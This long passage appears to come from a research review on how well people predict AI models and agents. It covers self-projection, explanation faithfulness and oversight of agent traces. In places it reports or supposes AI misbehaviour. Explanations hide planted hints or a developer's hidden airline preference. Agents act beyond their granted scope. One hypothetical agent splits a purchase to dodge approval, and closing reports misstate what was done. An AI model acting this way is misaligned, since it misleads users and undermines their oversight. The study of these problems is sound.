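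But the average predictions were much more accurate for people than for GPT-4o. The new participants gave away 20 tokens out of 100 and predicted that others would give 24, an error of 4 tokens. The first group's prediction of GPT-4o's choice was off by 17. In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, both groups predicted 49. People chose almost exactly that, while GPT-4o chose 24, about half as much. The second group was older and somewhat less generous, so small differences between the two experiments don't mean much, but these differences are large.

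If people's only mistake were to assume that an agent would choose as they would, it would be no harder to predict than a stranger. When people predict other people's choices, their individual errors roughly cancel out, but their predictions of GPT-4o's choices were wrong even on average. This weakens the case for treating agents as teammates, because expecting a new colleague to choose much as people usually do is a good starting point when the colleague is human but may be a poor one when it is an AI.

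### Judging ability from a few answers

The token problems have no correct answer, but users also have to judge whether an agent will get something right. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how seeing a model's answer to one question affects a person's belief that it will answer another correctly. They call this relationship the *human generalisation function*.

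To measure it, the researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples from 79 kinds of task, including law, literature and logic puzzles. When they paired questions at random, people's estimates usually didn't change. Few people thought an answer about a television sitcom had any bearing on arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were likely to change people's estimates.

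People generalised in fairly consistent ways, so BERT, a small language model trained on the examples, could predict which pairs would change their beliefs. It also predicted that wrong answers would change beliefs in 46% of cases and right answers in 32%. For instance, if a model fails a simple question about colours, people come to doubt its knowledge of chemistry, but a correct answer doesn't change their beliefs.

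When a person answers one question correctly, it is reasonable to expect them to answer related ones correctly too, but this expectation failed with the models of the time. Llama 2 correctly worked out an economic quantity, which made people more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also worked out which position a footballer ended up playing after some swaps, but failed an almost identical question about another player.

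When people expect a model's abilities to follow human patterns, a more capable model can be less useful. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user gives the first model only arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. She sees the second model solve an advanced problem, concludes that it can handle any mathematics, and gives it questions on arithmetic and both kinds of calculus. If there are 100 questions of each type, it gets 100 of the 300 wrong.

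The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models, using BERT in place of people. Of these, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when a mistake was no worse than a missed opportunity, and worst when a user would rely on a model only if she was 99% sure of it. The second result is weak, because the models' scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1.

People may also expect an AI to be more evenly capable than a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. Without feedback, they expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they did, and a human partner only 0.8 more.

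Other participants saw the real scores after each set. The researchers had chosen AI systems and human partners with nearly equal scores in each subject. Participants' estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets, then changed little and never reached the true figures. At the end, they still estimated the stronger AI systems' scores about 0.6 questions higher than those of equally good humans. They noticed that their partners were better at some subjects than others, but they expected an AI's abilities to be more closely correlated across subjects than a person's.

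Participants' estimates of their own scores mattered less when they judged an AI than when they judged a person. Those who thought they had done badly on a set also lowered their estimates for a human partner, but hardly changed them for an AI. This is compatible with the finding on self-projection because the two experiments measured different things. A person may well believe that an AI knows far more than she does and still expect it to share her attitude to money.

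People's experience with an AI on one task can affect what they expect from it on an unrelated one. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 people made 7,200 judgements, and their starting beliefs about an AI's accuracy on a new task depended on how earlier, unrelated tasks had gone. Within each task, they updated their beliefs less than Bayes' rule would justify. People with higher opinions of the AI delegated more. By contrast, most people in the experiment by Vafa and colleagues saw no connection between unrelated questions, possibly because they saw a single answer, which is easy to dismiss, while a run of successes or failures leaves an overall impression. If so, a traveller whose agent has handled her email well for a month may trust it too readily with visas.

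### Expecting hard tasks to be hard for AI

When people do generalise, they often judge by how difficult a task is for humans. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether this is a reliable guide, using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured a problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, and the average person 67%. But ChatGPT did no better on the problems people found easy than on the ones they found hard.

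The researchers asked 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person would do on a problem, and 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do. For each percentage point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans, predicted success fell by 0.65 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. Participants evidently realised that an AI might struggle with different problems than they do, but they corrected for this only about half as much as they should have. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. That makes sense for a person, since someone who can't solve easy problems probably can't solve hard ones.

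Dreyfuss and Raux then tested whether this affected delegation. They sorted problems into an easy set, on which people scored 78%, and a hard set, on which people scored 23%. The AI scored 66% on both. Participants made 60 choices between a human and the AI, and learned after each whether their pick had succeeded. Finally, they chose one or the other for ten more problems of each kind. The best plan was to use people for the easy set and the AI for the hard set, which would get 14.4 of the 20 right on average. Using the AI for everything would get 13.2.

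Half the participants used an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers. The other half used one that performed equally well but that the researchers called a "black box". In the first group, 34% used the AI for everything and 55% found the best plan, compared with 15% and 73% in the second. With only 117 participants the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a humanlike presentation encourages people to apply human standards to an AI.

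Descriptions of AI that people read elsewhere seem to matter less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave most of their 815 participants seven or eight pages about AI, in wording that either did or did not attribute human qualities to it. The wording had little or no effect on participants' opinions about topics such as AI's impact on society or who is responsible when it causes harm. Participants didn't predict an AI's behaviour, so the comparison is indirect, but rewriting news articles is unlikely to stop users from projecting human qualities onto AI.

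Human difficulty is still a useful guide to how well a model will do. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found across several families of models that tasks people find easy are generally easier for the models too. But even the larger and more heavily trained models made mistakes on easy tasks, and no level of difficulty was low enough for a user to safely stop checking. A user who assumes that models find the same tasks easy as people do will usually be right, but will miss errors in the simple steps she doesn't check.

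Researchers also disagree on whether strange mistakes put users off an AI more than understandable ones do. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents unhelpful answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful. For a question about which brand of car seat to buy, an understandable but unhelpful answer might explain where in the car to install one, while a strange one might recommend baby food. Of the participants who saw strange answers, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable ones.

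*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found no clear difference between the effects of failures on easy and hard tasks. In the experiment, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21. People who had seen it fail on the simplest diagrams bid 23 cents, and those who had seen it fail on the most complex bid 25. That 2-cent difference could easily be chance, although the experiment could have missed an effect of less than about 5 cents.

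The tool's tasks were ordered by difficulty, so even an odd pattern of failure was easy to spot. Anthis and colleagues suggest that users care about whether a system's strengths match what they expected and how clearly they can see those strengths. A pocket calculator is nothing like a person, since it multiplies perfectly but can't hold a conversation, yet people readily use one. Dewey's strange answers, by contrast, gave parents no pattern to learn. This fits the assembly-line experiments, in which people coped well with errors that followed a simple rule.

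### Mistaking a long answer for a reliable one

The text of an answer can mislead people as well. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a language model's explanations and judge how likely its answers were to be correct. They compared these judgements with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities.

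One of their measures is how often a random correct answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The three models they tested scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely errors that the explanations didn't convey.

People also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only about half right, and participants had no reason to expect such a hard selection. The selection doesn't explain why people found it so difficult to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

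In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People were more confident after reading a long explanation than a short one, and least confident when they read only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence.

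Words about certainty worked better. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's real confidence, people judged more accurately on both measures. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most lacked the knowledge to correct the model even when they suspected a mistake. A traveller who suspects that her AI agent has made a mistake could at least check the airline's website before the agent pays.

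### Which mistakes may outlast the models

Developers have since replaced the models behind most of these results, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Current leading models can solve nearly any school mathematics problem, so a user who misjudges which ones are hard for an AI would now lose very little. Uneven ability may still cause trouble in long tasks with many tools, which these experiments did not measure. Researchers also have to measure again, for each model, how far its choices are from the human average. He and colleagues accept that later models may come closer to what people expect.

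They think self-projection is more likely to last, because it doesn't depend on what the AI chooses. If two people with different tastes each expect the same agent to choose somewhat as they would, their predictions will differ, and at least one will be wrong however good the agent is. Personalisation should reduce the problem by making the agent choose differently for each person, but only for preferences it has learned. A traveller who is bringing a sick child this time, but hasn't told the agent, may still expect it to avoid a long layover because that seems obvious to her.

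Users are also the source of other mistakes, such as taking length as a sign of reliability or revising a first impression too slowly. Better AI models don't automatically correct these mistakes, and may hide them because users see fewer failures to learn from. No one yet knows whether self-projection persists after years of daily use. The traveller could ask someone with different tastes to predict what her agent will pay for a direct flight. If the person who spends more freely predicts the higher price, at least one of them is probably projecting.

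## Whether a model's own explanations help people predict it

The traveller can also ask her agent to explain itself. Suppose it has bought the $140 direct flight instead of the $90 one with a layover. She asks why, and it replies that 45 minutes was too short to change planes. This reply is a self-explanation, a model's own account of why it answered or acted as it did. A good self-explanation also helps her predict what the agent will do on future trips. After this one, she would expect it to buy the cheaper ticket when the layover is two hours. If it still buys the direct flight, the explanation misled her, even if it sounded sensible.

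### Testing an explanation by prediction

Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. Yanda Chen and colleagues applied it to language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). In their account, a person who has seen an input, the model's answer and its explanation forms a mental model. The person uses it to predict the model's answers to some new inputs and answers "can't tell" for the rest. Chen and colleagues wanted explanations to be general, so that they apply beyond the case at hand, and precise, so that the predictions are right.

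A right prediction doesn't prove that the explanation helped, since the person might have guessed correctly without it. Later studies therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation. With a model that diagnoses heart disease, the test goes like this:

1. The observer reads a description of a patient and the model's yes-or-no answer.
2. The researchers change the description, for example by making the patient older.
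3. The observer predicts what the model will answer about the changed patient.
4. The observer reads the model's explanation of its first answer and predicts again.
5. The researchers give the changed description to the model and check both predictions.

A prediction counts as right if it matches the model's answer, even when that answer is medically wrong. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the benefit as a *normalised simulatability gain*:

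$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.30. The explanations remove a net 9 of the 30 mistakes the observer would otherwise have made in 100 cases. The same nine-point rise from an accuracy of 0.90 would give a gain of 0.90, because the observer would have made only 10 mistakes. Explanations that lower accuracy from 0.70 to 0.64 give a gain of −0.20.

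The result depends heavily on how the researchers change the input. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from the 2023 paper, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. The observer then has to predict the model's answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't give the weight of a dollar bill, so a wrong prediction is little evidence of the explanation's quality. To avoid such cases, Mayne and colleagues mostly paired real records that differed in no more than two features.

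### Results for 18 models

The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 changed cases. The cases came from seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas, and each question had two possible answers. Five language models served as the observers, and four of them were also among the 18 tested.

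Every model's explanations helped observers predict it, reducing their errors by between 11% and 37%. For GPT-5.2, the observers' average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a 35% reduction in errors. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models wrote more helpful explanations, but the proprietary models showed no such trend.

To check whether any plausible explanation would have helped, whichever model wrote it, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced average gains of 30% to 36%, depending on the family, compared with 28% to 33% for the replacements. The difference was small but appeared in all five families.

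One case shows why a model's own explanation can help observers predict its answers better than another model's explanation does. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's listed low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers about a changed version of the case, in which the employee had more education and had been with the company longer. All five observers predicted a model's new answer correctly when they saw its own explanation and incorrectly when they saw the other model's.

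Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to self-knowledge that no outside model has. Song and colleagues dispute this kind of inference, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They argue that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most. The replacement explanations all came from other model families, so the comparison can't easily separate self-knowledge from similarity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence mixed. Still, the replacements provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit didn't require self-knowledge.

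### A principle that failed when the genders changed

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition. These figures may overstate the harm, because the observers might have got some of those cases wrong anyway.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on. It explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the genders, so that going straight on would kill the women. A reader who believed the explanation would expect GPT-5.2 to go straight on again, but it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

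Both choices spared the women, so a rule of sparing women would have predicted them better than the stated principle, but one pair of answers can't establish that the model follows that rule. In the income questions, explanations misled observers more often when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did, so the results don't show that models' explanations routinely conceal a bias.

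Moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, at 6%, and diabetes had the highest, at 43%. For one model, Gemma 3 12B, the explanations made its choices in the dilemmas harder to predict, with a gain of −30%. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the failures. For Qwen 3 32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from the explanations.

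### Language models as observers

No people took part in that experiment. Its results suggest that the benefit of explanations depends on who is predicting. The two strongest observers were right 78% to 79% of the time without explanations and gained about 5 percentage points with them. The other three started at 65% to 68% and gained 11 to 12 points.

The observers also all tended to expect too much change. When the model's answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and in 12% to 20% with them. Some of the benefit of explanations therefore came from correcting this tendency. People may not share it, so explanations might help them less.

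In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a more basic problem with using models instead of people as observers. The observers had to predict how a program would classify texts, such as whether it would label the subject of a short biography a dentist or a surgeon. The program had misclassified half the test cases, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. But on several datasets, observers given only the category names, without examples or explanations, scored above 70%. They were apparently classifying the texts themselves and making many of the same mistakes as the program. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

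Researchers can block this shortcut by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1". But Poché and colleagues found that the highest-scoring explanation then just revealed which profession each label stood for and contained no information about how the program decided.

There is still a case for using models as stand-ins for people, because experiments with people are slow and expensive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, cites earlier research in which stand-ins' scores correlated with people's judgements of how useful explanations were. That would justify using stand-ins to rank explanations, but it doesn't show that explanations help people as much as they help models. Mayne and colleagues' formula subtracts what observers could predict without an explanation, so they get no credit for solving the task themselves, but the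 gain it measures is still a language model's.

### When people made the predictions

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, presented as a "robot", would answer yes-or-no general knowledge questions. Participants saw a question with GPT-4's answer and then a follow-up, such as "Do some birds fly?" after "Do all birds fly?". They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then did both again after reading GPT-4's explanation. The researchers used 50 starting questions and changed each in seven ways.

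Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more right answers in 700. On Mayne and colleagues' measure, that is a gain of about 5%. Participants' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38. Steyvers and colleagues had similarly found that long explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The benefit also varied with the kind of follow-up:

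| How the follow-up differed | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key word with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Variation written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Each row covers only 100 predictions, so a six-point difference is six answers. When the follow-up reversed an assumption, people were right less than half the time, even with the explanation.

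Participants' comments suggest why some explanations helped and others didn't. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheaper school lunches to *eligible* students. A participant applied that criterion to the follow-up question and concluded that few students were guaranteed lunch. Another explanation said that a purchase was possible "if all conditions align", but the follow-up changed the conditions, and the participant couldn't tell whether the robot would still answer that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737. Some explanations misled participants. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, one participant assumed that the robot would treat police work as dangerous, though this detail didn't determine GPT-4's answer.

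Language models took the same kind of test. With explanations, a weaker model improved by about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 for people. The gap may be partly because the models could decline to guess, and did so less often when they had an explanation. The models and the people made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, and chance alone would produce 50%.

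Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help users understand a model, but such a small gain among 28 people is weak support for that. It is also weak evidence against the explanations current models give, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may explain themselves better. Mayne and colleagues tested much newer models, but without human participants. Explanations drawn from a model's activations may not do better. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such gain when a language model used three tools of that kind to predict another model's behaviour in ordinary use.

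### Reasoning, justifications and highlighted evidence

Six months later, the same two researchers compared different kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). Three small models answered questions about a passage of text. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, acted as the observer and predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions and, like the earlier one, had no human participants.

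Two of the explanations came from the model itself. It either reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards. The others came from *feature attribution*, a method that alters parts of the passage, measures how much the model's answer changes, and ranks the parts by their influence. The researchers put the results into words with a template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", or had GPT-4o mini write a smoother version. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly:

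| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Smoother wording didn't help, and single words were useless without the sentence around them. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of what it conveyed was about the passage rather than the model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 on average. For example, one question was about when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. The model noted in its reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of *Western* Medicine,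 and GPT-5 mini then correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer, which a careful reader of the passage could have predicted without any explanation.

Reasoning isn't always more helpful than an explanation. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more helpful than their reasoning, perhaps because the explanations named the important factors in about 135 words instead of 722. In Hong and Roth's earlier study, explanations and reasoning were about equally useful to the language models. A short answer that names the deciding factor may help the traveller more than pages of reasoning, but nobody has tested this with people who use agents.

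### Faithful explanations and useful ones

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the computation that produced the model's answer, and useful if it helps someone predict the model's other answers. Mayne and colleagues treat usefulness as a test of faithfulness, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the word "faithfulness" is too vague. Every measure of it assumes a particular interpretation of the explanation, and researchers have to justify that interpretation for their intended use.

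An explanation can help people predict a model without being faithful to the model's computation. Observers still gained 28% to 33% when the explanation came from a model in another family, which had no access to that computation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". If that is accurate, a user can predict every refusal, even if the model's internal computation is nothing like a word search.

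Conversely, a faithful explanation may be useless for prediction. The model that compared a hummingbird with a pea may have truthfully reported how it made the comparison, but the observer still couldn't predict what it would say about a dollar bill. In the comparison of explanation types, the lists of most influential words came from measuring what changed the model's answers, but they were almost no help to GPT-5 mini.

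Some explanations fail on both counts. Researchers often plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models used such hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tested whether an untrained Qwen model could foresee the effect of a hint. The model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, and correctly predicted about 10% of the answers that did change. Similarly, in experiments that psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, people confidently explained their choices with reasons that were demonstrably not the causes.

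Planted hints may be a poor guide to explanations in general, though. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning from which another model could predict their answers to a changed question. The training improved predictions by 35 points when the change was a planted hint, but by only 2 points when it was an ordinary variation on the question.

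Whether an explanation needs to be true or only predictive depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose the developer has told a traveller's agent to favour a partner airline whose flights happen to be direct. If the agent says "I chose it because it was direct", the traveller could use that explanation to predict dozens of bookings correctly. She would learn that it was false only when the agent bought a partner flight with a layover over a direct flight on another airline. The explanation would help her plan her week until then, but it would mislead her from the start about whose interests the agent serves.

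### From single answers to many-step tasks

All these gains are in predicting a single answer, usually a choice between two options. Researchers don't appear to have published a comparable test of agents, in which some people see the agent's explanation, others don't, and both groups predict how a long task will unfold. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) notes that existing evaluations of agents mostly measure whether the task succeeded and reveal little about how agents plan and carry it out.

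The benefit may be smaller for agents. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved predictions less when the changed case differed from the original in more features, and a later step in a booking can differ from an earlier one in almost everything. A traveller who knows why the agent rejected a 45-minute layover still doesn't know what it will do when the payment page fails or the airline offers a voucher.

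Errors also accumulate over a long task. At the accuracy achieved for GPT-5.2, explanations would raise an observer's chance of predicting five independent steps correctly from 20% to 37%. This assumes two options per step and a fresh explanation each time. An agent choosing among thirty flights could make many more choices that its user doesn't expect.

An agent may even describe its situation correctly and then act in a way that doesn't fit the description. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents moving through simple grid worlds described in text. They estimated the agents' beliefs about their surroundings from the agents' reports and internals. These estimates often reflected information about the task more reliably than the agents' actions did, so some failures seemed to arise in turning information into action. A user given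 an accurate account of what such an agent knows would wrongly predict that it will make the sensible move. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence of a different problem, that the plans and reasons agents give for using a tool may be plausible justifications that didn't determine what happened.

The closest evidence on many-step behaviour comes from models' forecasts of their own behaviour rather than their explanations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often they would do things such as give up a correct answer under pressure or break a policy during a task. They compared the forecasts with the models' measured behaviour in nine evaluations, several of which involved agents. A correlation of 1 between the two would mean that the forecasts showed exactly which situations made a behaviour more common, and a correlation of 0 would mean that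 they were no guide.

The models' forecasts about themselves had a correlation of only 0.04 when based on a general description of the situation, and 0.24 when the models were given the exact test questions. But when the researchers asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. The forecasts seemed to contain some information about how AI systems behave, but little about how the models themselves differed from other systems. On two evaluations built on τ²-bench, a test of conversational agents, the forecasts about themselves reached 0.11 and 0.22. Blandfort and Pawar point out that the models were shown only the start of each agent task, so the weak results may partly reflect how hard it is to predict a long interaction.

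This is consistent with the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured, because an explanation of one decision can name the facts that mattered in that case, while a forecast has to summarise a tendency across many situations. The traveller may therefore learn more by asking why the agent rejected a particular flight than by asking what kind of flights it usually rejects. She has particular reason to be wary of assurances about bad behaviour, since the models' forecasts about their own harmful conduct were 15 percentage points lower on average than their forecasts about that of AI agents in general.

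## Following long tasks through plans, action records and reports

An explanation usually covers one decision, but an agent rebooking a trip may take fifty steps and make choices the traveller never thinks to ask about. To follow them, she depends on what the product shows her while the agent works and after it finishes.

### What a working agent shows its user

Products differ in how much they display, but most draw on the same five kinds of record:

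- *The plan* lists the steps the agent intends to take, and some products let the user edit it first. It shows how the agent has interpreted the request. It can't cover choices that come up only when the agent reaches the airline's website.
- *Live steps* describe the current action, sometimes next to a view of the browser. A user who watches can learn how the agent reacts to obstacles, but watching uses up the time she hoped to save.
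- *Permission requests* interrupt the work before an action such as a payment. They teach the user when the agent stops to ask. They contain little about how it settled on that action, and nothing about actions that don't trigger a request.
- *The full trace* is the most complete record of what the agent did, but it includes reasons only where the model wrote some out, and those may not have determined the action.
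- *The closing report* is the agent's own summary of what it did and how the task turned out. It takes the least time to read and leaves out the most.

The model writes the plan and the report, but the software around it logs tool calls automatically. A user with access to the log and the patience to read it can therefore check the plan and the report against it.

### Claimed understanding

Software developers have more experience of long agent tasks than most people. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code, which writes and runs programs, and then surveyed 115 more. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behave, 24.3% said they partly understood and 0.9% said they did not understand at all. But almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or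 absent, including one who understood only the output and whatever else was observable.

In the same survey, 72 of the 115 respondents (62.6%) doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Since 84 respondents claimed full understanding, at least 41 gave both answers. The two answers are compatible, because someone may understand agents well enough to know that their accounts are unreliable. But a person with "full understanding" in that sense may still be unable to tell when a particular account is wrong.

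The survey and the interviews recruited people differently and asked different questions, so Salerno and colleagues warn against comparing their percentages directly. Still, a survey respondent only has to tick a box, without the follow-up questions an interviewer can ask. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, after trying to explain them step by step. In the experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, radio listeners came to feel they understood the recommender better even though their test scores hadn't improved.

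The survey didn't test whether practitioners could predict what an agent would do, so it can't show how accurate their mental models were. Their habits suggest that much of their understanding comes after the agent has acted. Of the respondents, 73.9% checked the agent's changes by hand and 67.0% looked at its reasoning, logs or trace. These checks show what happened in one run. One interviewee approved an action with a clear idea of what it would do, but the agent did something else.

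### What people learn from permission requests

Users could learn a little about how an agent works from its permission requests, if they read them, because they see each action before it happens and can compare it with what they expected. Among the 107 respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time.

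Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests. Most of those requests may be reasonable, so the figure alone doesn't prove inattention. Another experiment they describe provides stronger evidence. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and a human had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority.

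A user who refuses an agent's request may know less than she thinks about what it will do next. One interviewee turned down several requests while an agent was fixing a program. The agent then stopped asking and tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it stayed within the same limits. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. In both cases, the user knew what the agent had permission to do but not how it would use that permission. Similarly, a traveller who refuses a $300 return fare might later find that her agent has bought two $145 one-way tickets, each just below the price that requires her approval.

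### Errors people miss with the full trace available

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people find an agent's mistakes in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that works in a web browser and displays its plan, its actions, summaries of them and screenshots.

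In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the person and the agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 recipe searches, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The most common problem in the aquarium task, which occurred in six runs, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

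Without saying so, Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family lived outside Washington State when it priced aquarium tickets, but that they lived in the state when it priced tickets to a children's museum. The aquarium's website required visitors to tick a box to claim the residents' price, while the museum listed all its prices on one page. The agent may have taken the path with the fewest clicks. If so, a user who knew this could predict both choices, but someone who had seen only the museum run might conclude that the agent knew where she lived.

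In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions, and another was a short text with links to the evidence. The third, which the researchers called a specification, listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each kind of summary had different tasks and only two wrong answers, so the tasks may account for some of the difference.

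Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. This resembles the self-projection that He and colleagues measured, since people took a method similar to their own as evidence that the agent had carried it out properly. The flowchart showed the method most prominently and had the lowest score.

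For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the reader to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new display for four and an ordinary trace for the other four.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
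|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7, all judgements | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements came from participants rejecting fewer right answers. The new display made people faster and more confident, most of all when they were wrong, but did not help them find more errors.

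The rise in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers is based on 11 judgements per display, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero. The green ticks are a plausible cause, because the researchers added them by hand according to the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that participants had a browser and often redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the displays.

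### When a picture of the run helps

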